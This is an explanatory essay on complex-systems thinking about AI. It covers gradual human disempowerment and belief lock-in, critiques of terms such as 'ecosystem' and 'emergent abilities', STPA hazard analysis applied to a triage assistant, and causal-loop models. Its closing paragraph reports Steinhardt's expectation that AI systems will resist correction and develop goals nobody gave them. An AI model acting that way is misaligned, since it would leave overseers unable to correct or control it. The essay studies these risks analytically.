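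In the persistence formula, r for the present order has risen from about 0.001 to 0.03. Gradual disempowerment does not require a shock, because people could lose their influence during decades of peace and economic growth. Kasirzadeh's account implies that governments should monitor spare capacity and recovery times, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' account implies that they should monitor who earns, spends and decides.

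*Dimensional Characterization* treats the two accounts as one category and models only a narrow version of the second, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. Its remedies are to manage how AI enters society and make sure people's needs are met. These could prevent absolute disempowerment, but a generous income from an AI-run economy would not reduce relative disempowerment.

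### Objections and replies

Past technology eliminated many jobs, yet most people ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. Someone using a calculator, for example, still had to know what to calculate. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, people may have no more complex work to move into. The disagreement is mainly about whether there will still be valuable work that people do better than AI or that customers want a person to do. The labour share stayed stable as electricity and computers spread, which is some evidence that such work will remain, but how well this predicts the effects of AI depends on how much AI resembles those technologies.

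People could also own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues accept that company shares, redistribution or a universal basic income might let people benefit from growth after their wages have disappeared. They doubt that this would preserve people's influence, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to oversee. This seems hasty, since shareholders already own companies whose daily work they can't follow, and they keep some control by replacing the management. Owners' influence over AI would depend on whether they could still judge the results and switch to another system, which depends partly on AI oversight and competition.

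Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed what was happening and tried to stop it, their usual means of resistance would weaken together. A government might protect jobs, but companies would be using their growing wealth to influence that government and its voters. This could make resistance harder, but it wouldn't necessarily make it fail. Step 6 of the chain takes time, and early in the process most voters still work and most governments still depend on taxing them. The case for irreversibility therefore assumes that people will delay until they have lost much of their power to act.

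Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. A system that faithfully served a manager might warn, truthfully and in time, that replacing the staff will weaken everyone's position in the long run, but the manager may do it anyway if competitors are replacing theirs. Good advice could still help governments agree on common rules, so alignment remains relevant to the problem.

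*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in both Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt, because disempowerment could create balancing loops that slow AI progress. Companies now sell many of their products to households, so a fall in household income might cut the revenue that pays for new data centres. Political unrest could also delay their construction. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI-run businesses would replace households as customers, but those businesses would need to become large customers before household demand fell too far.

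### A model of locked-in beliefs

Lock-in could also affect what people believe. Unlike the belief spirals of single users, this would be a loop across a whole population, in which AI systems learn people's beliefs, repeat them to everyone and then learn from the result. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. They model a group of N agents, people and AI, who try to estimate an unknown quantity from evidence and from one another's beliefs. If λ₁ and λ₂ measure how far people and AI trust each other, the critical threshold is

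(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

The team ran 15 simulations at each of three settings:

| (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | The group's belief moved towards the truth |
| 1.0 | It still moved towards the truth, but the group became overconfident |
| 1.1 | The group settled on a false value in every simulation |

The left-hand side works like a loop gain. A simplified version, which is not the team's own model, suggests why the threshold matters. Suppose an observation enters the loop and, on each trip round, people mistake its echo for new evidence. With a gain of 0.9, each old observation counts at most ten times, so errors in different observations can still cancel out. With a gain of 1.1, an observation from 50 rounds ago counts about 1,280 times as much as the newest one, so the group's belief depends mostly on what the first few observations happened to be.

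The belief is permanent in this simplified version because trust levels are fixed. If the gain fell from 1.1 to 0.9 after those 50 rounds, the first observation's weight would shrink from about 1,280 to 17 over the next 50, and the group could recover. People might withdraw trust this way after a public mistake. So a gain above 1 creates a strong tendency toward a false belief, but lock-in also requires something to keep trust high.

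The factor N − 1 also needs care, because a model that learns from more people normally gives each of them less weight. Trust levels of 0.1 each are enough to reach the threshold with 101 agents, and 0.0001 each would be enough with 100 million and one. Any popular chatbot might seem to have crossed it already if this lower weight were ignored. If the model's trust in each person is inversely proportional to the number of users, the gain doesn't grow with N. Researchers would therefore need to measure both links on a real service before applying the threshold to it.

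Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations with language models and analysed real conversations between people and GPT models. They treat a loss of diversity across the group as an observable sign of lock-in, and report that diversity fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts this, because each release gives users a model that has learned from newer human text. But a release also changes the model's style and abilities, and it may attract different users or lead existing users to try different tasks, any of which could reduce diversity without a feedback loop.

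A stronger test would follow the same people over time, record what they believe outside their conversations, and compare them with similar people who don't use the product. The model and data make a population-wide loop worth investigating. They don't show that society's beliefs are converging on falsehoods, and a few years of conversations couldn't show that any such change is irreversible.

### Telling slow change from lock-in

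A falling labour share would be consistent with several very different claims about society. The table uses the share of work that people do as the state variable and gives an observation that would support each claim.

| Claim | What it means | Observation that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow change | An outside cause, such as cheaper AI, pushes the share down | The share stops falling when AI stops getting cheaper or better |
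| Reinforcing loop | Each fall causes a further fall | Regions that lose jobs to AI by chance later lose more than similar regions, through changes in law or training that followed the first losses |
| Tipping point | The direction of change depends on which side of a threshold the share is | Similar regions just above and just below some level move apart, and the lower ones don't recover when the original cause disappears |
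| Irreversibility | No available action can bring the share back up | Serious and well-funded attempts to restore human work keep failing, for a reason that time won't remove |

A reinforcing loop with a gain below 1 enlarges a change but has no tipping point. Crossing a tipping point can be reversible. The office at full delegation would be locked in only if nobody could cut delegation below 40%, for example because the staff had forgotten how to do the work.

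No observation can prove strict irreversibility, because a later attempt might succeed. Failed attempts can only make a low r more believable for the period and methods tried. But an organisation can measure early how hard it would be to go back. Each year, a tax office could handle one week's cases without AI and record how many its staff complete. If they complete 90% of the usual number in the first year and 30% in the fifth, the office is becoming harder to return to human control, even if its ordinary performance has improved every year.

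## When do complex-systems terms explain, and when do they hide the mechanism?

"Lock-in" has a definite meaning for a tax office that measures each year how much work its staff could still do without AI. People often use complex-systems terms without any such measurement. Critics object that "ecosystem" makes business decisions look like facts of nature, that "emergence" and "attractor" can rename a puzzle without solving it, and that some reported thresholds come from how researchers score results. A term can be subject to just one of these criticisms.

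### "Ecosystem" and who sets the rules

Singapore's stock exchange has advertised itself to companies as "one trusted ecosystem". Maria Farrell (2022), in *Your platform is not an ecosystem*, objects that an ecosystem consists of living things that nobody invited and the physical environment they interact with. That definition excludes both an exchange that polices its members and the products Google attaches to its Android operating system. Farrell argues that companies use the word to suggest competition and choice where a single owner makes the rules.

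She remembers an early computer program about rabbits and foxes, which helps to show why ownership matters. The standard equations for such a program are

dR/dt = aR − bRF

dF/dt = cRF − mF

where R is the number of rabbits, F the number of foxes, a the rabbits' growth rate and m the foxes' death rate. The constant b measures how well foxes hunt, and c how much each fox's catch adds to the fox population. The two populations rise and fall in turn, averaging m/c rabbits and a/b foxes. With invented monthly values of a = 0.5, b = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and m = 0.1, the averages are 1,000 rabbits and 50 foxes. If the foxes hunted twice as well, b and c would both double, and the averages would fall to 500 rabbits and 25 foxes.

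Better hunting therefore leaves fewer foxes, and they can't change this because they don't control the constants. The owner of an app store controls many of them, including the commission and the criteria on which apps compete. Farrell adds that large platforms lobby governments and buy potential rivals.

The media scholar Anthony Nadler makes a similar criticism of the phrase "news ecosystem" in Columbia Journalism Review's *The limitations of the ‘news ecosystem’ metaphor* (2021). His doubts began with a 2009 speech in which the writer Steven Johnson predicted that news in general would flourish online, as technology news already had. Nadler thinks the metaphor leads people to picture separate outlets struggling to survive, and distracts them from policies that could change the conditions those outlets face. He grants that the metaphor draws attention to how outlets depend on one another.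 He and Farrell both prefer "built environment", which reminds people that the rules were made by people and can be changed.

Jiang (2023), in *(AI)sland Ecologies*, extends the criticism to AI. Companies advertise open AI ecosystems, but the start-ups in them train their systems on computers owned by Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and depend on the same companies to reach customers. Jiang also argues that the ecosystem metaphor draws attention away from the mines, energy and labour that AI requires. Yet Arthur Tansley, the British ecologist who introduced the term in 1935, wanted to draw attention to exchanges between organisms and their physical surroundings.

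Adrian Ivakhiv's *In defense of ecological metaphor* (2021) replies to Nadler that the trouble lies in popular ideas about ecology. Real ecosystems have no goal and may never reach a stable state, so ecology doesn't imply that competition will produce the best result for everyone. Ivakhiv also counts political and economic decisions as part of a media ecology. On this view, a model of an app store that omits its owner leaves out part of the ecosystem. The remedy would be to make the commission a variable instead of a constant, with an equation for how the owner changes it.

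Policymakers have a more practical reason to use the word "ecosystem". A regulator who wants companies to assess an algorithm's effects before using it has to consider developers, buyers, auditors and the people affected together, since each depends on what the others do. The computer scientist and ethicist Bernd Stahl uses the metaphor for this kind of work. According to Jiang, Stahl knows how easily it serves corporate interests, so he gives his AI ecosystem an explicit purpose, human flourishing. Jiang objects that this makes all other living things serve people. According to Ivakhiv, an ecosystem has no purpose, so Stahl's has to come from ethics. His use of the metaphor is reasonable as long as he defends that purpose on ethical grounds.

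Farrell herself shows that ecological language can support regulation. She compares online disinformation to the algae that spread when fertiliser runs off into rivers, and notes that environmental law makes polluters pay for such damage. The political criticism therefore works best against the inference from "this is an ecosystem" to "nobody designed it, so leave it alone". *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to reject that inference for AI. It describes how cloud companies partner with, invest in and buy firms at every level of the industry, and how dominant firms shape the laws they compete under. Yet it also uses the term "funding ecosystem", apparently for organisations that depend on one another for money, which does little harm but adds little to the explanation.

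### Does "emergence" explain anything?

A model of the app store that included its owner might still not explain why the store behaves as it does. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that people say "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" as if this explained intelligence. He argues that everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller parts, so the statement rules nothing out and leads to no new predictions. He accepts saying that something "emerges from" a specific model with working parts. To test a sentence that contains "emergent", he suggests deleting the word or replacing it with "magic" to see whether the meaning changes.

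The word "emergent" can add information without explaining the mechanism. Calling a traffic jam emergent means that it results from how the drivers interact. This rules out a crash further up the road as the whole explanation, but it doesn't explain how the jam forms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each driver slows down 10% more than the driver in front. If the first car slows by 5 km/h, the car 20 places behind it slows by about 34 km/h. The jam emerges from this overreaction, and anyone can test that explanation by asking drivers to leave longer gaps.

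"Attractor" has a similar weakness. Saying that two chatbots ended up repeatedly thanking each other "because that state is an attractor" mostly restates that such conversations tend to end there. The term does add a prediction, that the conversation will return to this state after a small disturbance. But a prediction isn't necessarily an explanation, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it.

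Philosophers of neuroscience have argued about this distinction in detail, partly over a model of moving fingers. Someone who wags both index fingers from side to side in parallel, faster and faster, will at some speed slip into a mirror-image movement. In the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model, φ is how far one finger's cycle is ahead of the other's, 0° for mirror-image movement and 180° for parallel movement. It changes at the rate

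dφ/dt = −A sin φ − 2B sin 2φ

A small deviation ε from 180° changes at the rate (A − 4B)ε, so parallel movement is an attractor only if B is greater than A/4. The ratio B/A falls as the fingers speed up. Once it drops below 1/4, mirror-image movement is the only attractor left.

The equation describes the switch very well. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that such a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism behind it. A scientist who uses the model without knowing what A and B stand for in the nervous system has described the switch without explaining it. The same criticism applies to the 40% tipping point of the office that delegates decisions to AI.

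### Explanations that leave out the details

A description of one mechanism can't explain why systems with different mechanisms behave alike. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a very simple model can explain this by showing why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant. Rice (2022), in *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, uses the physicists' term *universality class* for a set of systems that behave similarly despite possibly drastic physical differences.

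Random loss of variety, which is not their example, shows how this might work. It affects both words in model collapse and genes in small animal populations. Suppose a variant has a share x, and each round consists of n copies, each copied from a randomly chosen member of the previous round. On average x doesn't change, but the probability that two randomly picked copies differ, 2x(1 − x), shrinks on average by a fraction 1/n every round. If n is 20, half of this variety is gone after about 14 rounds, and if n is 1,000, after about 690.

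The calculation applies whether a neural network or a cell makes the copies. It requires only a limited number of copies, no preference for either variant and no outside supply. The last condition suggests a remedy, since a steady inflow of human text can bring a lost word back. So a model that omits nearly everything about neural networks can still help someone decide what to do.

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, doubts that minimal models provide a separate kind of explanation. He argues that Batterman and Rice's account risks becoming the view they reject, that a model explains because it shares certain features with the real system. The example of lost variety seems to support him, because the model and the real systems all involve random copying in limited numbers. Lange also objects that, since the model and the real system belong to the same class, the account gives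 no reason why the model explains the system and not the reverse.

Batterman and Rice use the renormalization group to show that details are irrelevant. This method comes from physics, where it shows which small-scale details stop mattering at larger scales. Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, argues that the method isn't enough by itself to show that details are irrelevant.

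A minimal model explains a shared pattern only if someone shows that the omitted details make no difference. Similar curves aren't enough to show this, because goldfish and groups of AI agents, for example, may both need a critical number to grow, but for different reasons.

The "spiritual bliss" conversations have not been fully explained. The pattern appeared in language models from several companies, but at least for DeepSeek, it depended on the opening message. A minimal model of these conversations could therefore leave out many differences between the language models but would have to include the opening message.

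### When the threshold comes from the score

Both sides of that argument assume the pattern is real. In the best-known dispute about emergence in AI, critics denied that there was a sudden change to explain. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tests, including multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

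Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers scored the answers could produce such jumps. If a task has 20 steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, then the chance of success is

p²⁰

Increasing p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises success from 12% to 82%, with no jump in the underlying skill. For illustration, the table assumes that making a model ten times larger halves its error rate per step.

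| Relative size of model | Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of 20 | Whole tasks right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 12 | 0.004% |
| 10 | 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 19.5 | 60% |

The third column shows improvement from the start, with the largest gain between the two smallest models. The last column makes it look as if the first two models can't do the task and the ability then appears. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 50 tasks, the second model would get every one wrong 56% of the time, and its developers might conclude that it had no ability.

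Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on arithmetic problems, using models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, came from two scores that give no partial credit. In image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities, they produced apparent jumps by choosing a suitable score.

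The scores in the steep column are still a fair measure of usefulness, though a poor guide to what changed inside the model. Someone who needs all 20 steps done correctly gets far more from a model with 99% accuracy per step than from one with 90%. Such scores can also help create a real threshold. If managers delegate a task only once AI completes it 80% of the time, a gradual gain in skill could lead many offices to delegate at about the same moment.

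Later work showed that scoring doesn't account for every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, rather than by size. On some tasks, models stayed at the level of random guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve. This happened even with scores that change gradually. The result doesn't identify what a model learns at that threshold.

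Gradual improvement can also be hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues studied multiple-choice tests, where the result depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a hypothetical model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the closest wrong option 32%. If a larger model raises the right option to 34%, it answers correctly if the wrong option stays at 32%, but not if the wrong option rises to 36%. A forecaster therefore has to predict both probabilities.

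A temporary push can help distinguish a tipping point from a score that just rises steeply, which the curve alone can't do. If someone raises delegation in the office from 35% to 45% and then stops interfering, delegation keeps climbing. If someone raises a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% by giving it a reference book, and then takes the book away, success on the whole task should fall back to 12%.

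### One word with two meanings

"Emergent ability" caused trouble partly because researchers defined it narrowly, while it suggested something more dramatic to everyone else. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) study AI terms that work this way in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. With "alignment", for example, the public may think of harmony between AI and human values, while the technical work often consists of training a model to match a limited set of recorded preferences. A company can benefit from the public meaning and fall back on the technical one when challenged. LaCroix and colleagues call this *glosslighting*, from "glossary" and "gaslighting". A speaker can do it without intending to deceive anyone, if the misunderstanding was foreseeable.

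Their analysis also applies to complex-systems terms. A researcher who reports an emergent ability may mean only that larger models pass a test that smaller ones fail. A journalist may take this to mean that the ability appeared from nowhere, which sounds more impressive and more alarming. "Ecosystem" is also used in two ways, to mean a group of connected companies and to mean something natural and healthy.

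Foreseeable misunderstanding is an easy criterion to meet, though. Physicists call force times distance "work", and students predictably misread it. LaCroix and colleagues are mainly concerned with morally or politically loaded words that could seriously mislead the public or policymakers if misread. They accept metaphors that remain provisional and limited to one field. For example, reinforcement learning researchers borrowed ideas about rewards from psychology, and the resulting algorithms later helped neuroscientists interpret the brain chemical dopamine.

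In the 1970s, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested that they use a meaningless label such as G0034, and then try to convince someone that G0034 really did some understanding. Relabelling complex-systems terms in the same way shows whether they have a definition that researchers can check. If "attractor" becomes G0034, researchers can still test whether conversations approach G0034 from many openings and return to it after a disturbance. "A healthy AI ecosystem" usually has no definition to test once the words "healthy" and "ecosystem" are removed.

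Vertesi and colleagues would doubt that better definitions achieve much. They regard the endless argument over what AI is as a decoy that keeps critics busy while a few companies gain power. In 2023, for example, many academics, charities and entrepreneurs had to present their work as relevant to AI to get funding, and a clearer definition would not have changed who controlled the money. Their warning about the limits of clearer language is fair, but definitions can also affect decisions about power. A regulator who hears that abilities appear without warning may choose different safety rules from one who knows that accuracy per step has been rising for years.

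### A test with five parts

Someone who makes a complex-systems claim should be able to name a state variable, a rule for how it changes, the timescale, a rival explanation, and an intervention whose result would depend on which explanation is right. The table applies this test to two claims. The first is that retraining a shop's recommender on its own customers' purchases makes the shop's sales more concentrated. The second is Johnson's prediction, as Nadler recounts it, that the internet would become an ecosystem in which news of every kind flourishes.

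| What the claim should name | Retraining concentrates sales | The online ecosystem will make news flourish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State variable | The Gini coefficient of the shop's total sales | Unclear: outlets, reporters or readers |
| Update rule | The recommender learns from past purchases and then influences the next month's | None, except that new growth replaces the old |
| Timescale | Months | "Eventually" |
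| Rival explanation | The algorithm favours popular products from the first day, with or without retraining | None, though technology readers and advertisers may simply have moved online first |
| Intervention | Keep recommending but stop retraining | None |

The claim about the shop could be false, but it passes because we know what result would refute it. If retraining matters, a shop that stops retraining should end up with less concentrated sales than one that continues, whereas the rival explanation predicts no difference. The simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues can't settle this on its own, because both explanations predict the rise in concentration it showed. Researchers would need to run each version several times, since even identical runs can end differently by chance.

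The claim that news would flourish fails. Nadler points out that job cuts continued for years, even at online outlets such as BuzzFeed, while advertising money went to Google and Facebook. Someone who believed the claim could always reply that news would flourish later.

A more careful version could pass. One such version is that after a newspaper closes, online outlets will restore the number of paid reporters in the area within five years, because the newspaper's former readers and advertisers will pay for new ones. The rival explanation is that the advertising has moved permanently to the large platforms. A government could test the two by subsidising reporting in half of the affected areas, chosen at random. The unsubsidised areas should catch up within the five years if the market recovers by itself, and stay behind if the platforms have taken the advertising.

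## How is systems theory used to find hazards in AI systems?

A hospital about to install an AI system has to find the dangers before anyone gets hurt, so it can't wait years for an experiment like the one on local news. Safety engineers have long faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plants, and some researchers now apply a method from that work to AI. They look for *hazards*, meaning states of a system that could lead to harm, such as a very ill patient waiting unnoticed.

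### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In December 1999, NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander during descent. The most likely explanation is that the legs jolted the touchdown sensors as they unfolded, and that the software later treated this signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce these brief false signals, but the software's written requirements didn't mention them.

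Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that in many modern accidents each part works as specified, and the accident comes from how the parts interact. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists typical sources of such accidents, including bad timing, false assumptions in one part about another, and poor coordination between people and automation.

Analysts use older methods mainly to look for failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst asks how each part could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis (FTA), the analyst starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In an invented example, a car loses its brakes only if two independent circuits fail on the same day, and each fails on one day in 1,000, so the tree gives a risk of one in a million per day. That figure could be correct,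 but it would not cover a day when both circuits work and the software releases the brakes at the wrong moment, unless the analyst had thought of that event and added it to the tree.

In the early 2000s, Leveson proposed treating safety as a problem of control. In her model, people and machines keep a system safe by enforcing limits on what it does, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate, whether or not a part has failed.

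### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have parts that interact in ways operators can't foresee, and they are also tightly coupled, so one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more interactions. For example, ten parts form 45 pairs that could interact, and adding two safety devices raises the number to 66.

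Perrow also thought that such systems need contradictory forms of control, because the people on the spot must decide how to handle unforeseen interactions, while tight coupling requires strict central control. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley replied with studies of what they called high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, officers give the orders in routine work, but when things get busy, authority passes to whoever knows most. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews also train constantly and report their own mistakes.

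Neither side can easily prove its case. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so its studies can't show that these habits produced the records. Perrow's supporters can always say that the accident hasn't happened yet. Leveson objects that both sides confuse reliability with safety, since reliable parts can still interact dangerously, as the lander's probably did. Still, Perrow's two properties suggest something a designer can change. Making an AI agent wait an hour before deleting a database gives someone time to step in, though it doesn't make the agent's interactions easier to foresee.

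### A triage assistant, step by step

Leveson and John Thomas turned the control model into a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which they describe in their *STPA Handbook*. Analysts can start STPA before a detailed design exists, when changes are still easy to make.

Suppose an emergency department buys an AI assistant that suggests whether a new patient is urgent or routine. A nurse makes the decision, a manager sets the rules and a vendor maintains the software.

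The first step is to name the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the main loss is a patient's death or avoidable injury, and the main hazard is that an urgent patient waits in the routine queue. A shortage of ambulances could also cause deaths, but it lies outside the system's boundary because the nurse, manager and vendor can't do anything about it.

The second step is to map who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Analysts normally draw a diagram with the highest authority at the top, but a table can hold the same information.

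| Controller | What they control | Their actions | Their feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | The assistant | Retrain it or change its settings | How often nurses accept its suggestions |
| Manager | The nurse's work | Set staffing, time targets and rules for overriding the assistant | Triage times and number of overrides |
| Nurse | The patient's place in the queue | Give, raise or lower a priority | The patient's condition and the assistant's suggestion |

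The last column already shows a gap, since none of the three learns what happened to the patient after triage.

The third step is to ask how each action could be unsafe. STPA uses four standard types of unsafe action, applied here to the nurse giving a patient urgent priority.

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Not given when needed | The nurse leaves a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the routine queue |
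| Given when it creates a hazard | The nurse gives the last urgent bed to someone with a sprained wrist |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse makes a patient urgent an hour after their blood pressure dropped |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The nurse moves a patient back to the routine queue because a painkiller has lowered their fever |

The fourth step is to trace how each unsafe action could happen. The patient with sepsis takes beta blockers, which slow the heart and can hide the fast pulse that sepsis often causes. The assistant doesn't receive medication lists, so it suggests "routine". The nurse thinks he looks ill but assumes the assistant has accounted for his medication. The manager also requires a written reason for every override, which takes three minutes, and the target for each patient is five minutes. For both reasons, the nurse accepts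 the suggestion.

Nothing has broken, because the contract allows the assistant to miss 5% of urgent patients and the nurse followed the rules. Suppose 100 urgent patients arrive each month and the assistant misses five. Before the manager required written reasons, nurses caught four of those five. Now they catch one, so four urgent patients are left in the routine queue instead of one. A test of the assistant alone would show that it identified 95% of urgent patients both before and after the change.

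The feedback makes the problem worse. As nurses override the assistant less often, the vendor sees acceptance rise from 88% to 96% of patients and concludes that the assistant has improved. If the vendor then retrains the assistant on the nurses' recorded decisions, the assistant will learn that patients like this one can wait.

An FMEA would probably list "assistant rates an urgent patient too low" and name the nurse as the safeguard, but it gives the analyst less reason to ask whether the manager's paperwork has weakened that safeguard. STPA leads to a new requirement that a nurse must be able to raise a patient's priority above the assistant's suggestion in one step, without giving a reason. The table shows that the vendor must provide the button and the manager must change the rule.

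Analysts must then repeat the analysis, because a requirement can also create hazards. If nurses can raise priorities freely, they may do it so often that the urgent queue fills up, which is the second type of unsafe action. The manager therefore needs new feedback on how many of the patients whom nurses moved up needed urgent care.

### What analysts have found in AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three real AI systems. The first, from the Netherlands, uses a linear model to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second, from Canada, uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third is a group of image generators that artists use to make storyboards. The team's sources ranged from a published paper and a meeting with the developers for the sepsis model to eight interviews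 and a workshop with 15 people for the image generators.

The four steps could be applied to AI systems, but each needed some adjustment. The list of losses had to include more than death and damage, such as the loss of a doctor's reputation or an artist's creativity. The roles in the control diagram were also less fixed than in a machine. The sepsis warning is only feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software is in effect controlling them. Likewise, the triage assistant should have had its own row in the table of controllers as soon as the manager discouraged overrides.

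Several causes of unsafe actions came up repeatedly. Developers often trained models on datasets that others had collected, and had no way to report problems back to the collectors. Users misunderstood what the system could do. Rismani and colleagues think one group of causes is particular to AI, in which retraining, updates or new uses change what a system does faster than anyone changes the safeguards.

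Rismani and colleagues point out that the sepsis model could pass a test of accuracy or fairness and still contribute to a death, if a doctor trusted it too much or misread its warning. This is a good argument for including the doctor in the analysis. But the study didn't compare STPA with another method on the same systems, or check whether the hazards it found later caused harm. One researcher did most of the analysis, then checked it with experts and against published work. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's views, and that STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which is a poor fit for collaboration between people.

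*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published safety argument for the most advanced models and reports that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

A team can also follow the procedure badly. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of one project, which may not have involved AI, against an industry standard published in March 2025. Of the 68 items that applied, 57 received a score of 0, the lowest possible. The standard's newness may partly excuse the team, but the result shows that a team's claim to have done an STPA can guarantee little about the quality of the analysis.

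### Drawing the loops

A control diagram shows who can act on what. It can easily miss influences that nobody exercises on purpose, such as the way fewer overrides make the triage assistant look better. A *causal-loop diagram* is designed to include these influences. An arrow from one quantity to another gets a plus sign if increasing the first raises the second, and a minus sign if increasing the first lowers the second. Two short lines across an arrow mark a delay. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, and one with an odd number is balancing.

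Martin and colleagues, most of them at Google, use lending as their example. When members of a group repay their loans, the group's average credit score rises, so more members get loans and repayments increase. Every link in this loop is positive, which makes it reinforcing. When members default, the average score falls, so fewer get loans and defaults decrease. This loop is balancing because it has one negative link, from defaults to credit score.

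As with the map of the office that delegates decisions, the diagram can't show which loop is stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each repaid loan adds 10 points to a borrower's score and each default takes off 30. In a group that repays 80% of its loans, the average change is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2 points per loan

In a group that repays 60%, it is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 points per loan

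The same diagram describes both groups, though one is gaining access to credit and the other is losing it.

Delays matter just as much. Suppose the triage department is suddenly short of 100 nurse-hours a week, and each month the manager corrects 80% of the shortage shown in the latest figures. With up-to-date figures, the shortage falls to 20 hours after one month and 4 after two. With figures that are two months old, the manager keeps adding staff after the shortage has gone. There is a surplus of 156 hours by month six and a shortage of 215 by month ten. The loop is balancing in both cases, but the delay makes the swings grow.

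Martin and colleagues therefore recommend turning the diagram into equations once people agree on its shape. They simulated 20 years of lending to two groups, one with a repayment probability of 0.8 and the other of 0.6. In year ten, the lender either halved the credit score required for a loan or gave borrowers with low scores longer to repay. The two policies were almost equally profitable for the lender. Giving borrowers longer to repay raised average scores in both groups, especially in the one that repaid less often, while halving the required score widened the gap between the groups.

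They conclude that the lower requirement appears to put the second group at a disadvantage. But they also report that scores changed in almost the same way when the policy stayed the same, so the simulation gives little evidence that the requirement caused the disadvantage. The model is deliberately simple and mainly shows how the method works, though it does support their point that a lender who looked only at profit would see no reason to prefer either policy.

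### Arguments for a complex-systems view of AI safety

STPA examines one system at a time. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed in 2022 that people working on AI safety apply the same thinking to their whole field. Researchers often ask how a project would directly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they argue that many of the most important causes in a complex system are indirect, such as deadline pressure, small safety budgets and too many false alarms. These are worth addressing even if nobody can prove that they caused a particular accident, just as it is wise to avoid smoking even though nobody can prove that it caused a particular person's cancer. Hendrycks and Woodside especially emphasise safety culture, the general attitude to safety in an organisation or field, which Leveson considers the most important thing to fix.

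Researchers could show that smoking is dangerous by counting cancers among many smokers and non-smokers. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that nobody can do this for human extinction, and suggest relying on factors that have made other dangerous technologies safer. That is reasonable, but people can claim that almost any activity helps indirectly, so the claim needs support from an earlier result that someone can check. For example, a laboratory that says its safety culture has improved could count how many near misses its staff report and measure how long it takes to fix the causes.

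Hendrycks and Woodside also say that breaking a complex system into parts and then combining the results distorts it. This is often true, but epidemic models divide people into groups, such as the infected and the immune, and still describe an outbreak's sudden growth. Simon's building with thick walls between its rooms is another exception.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in 2023 that neural networks are complex adaptive systems and will therefore be hard to control. In his examples from outside AI, a road built to relieve congestion attracts new drivers, and a predator brought into a park to remove an invasive species also eats native animals. Steinhardt expects AI systems to resist correction in similar ways, and in particular to develop goals that nobody gave them.

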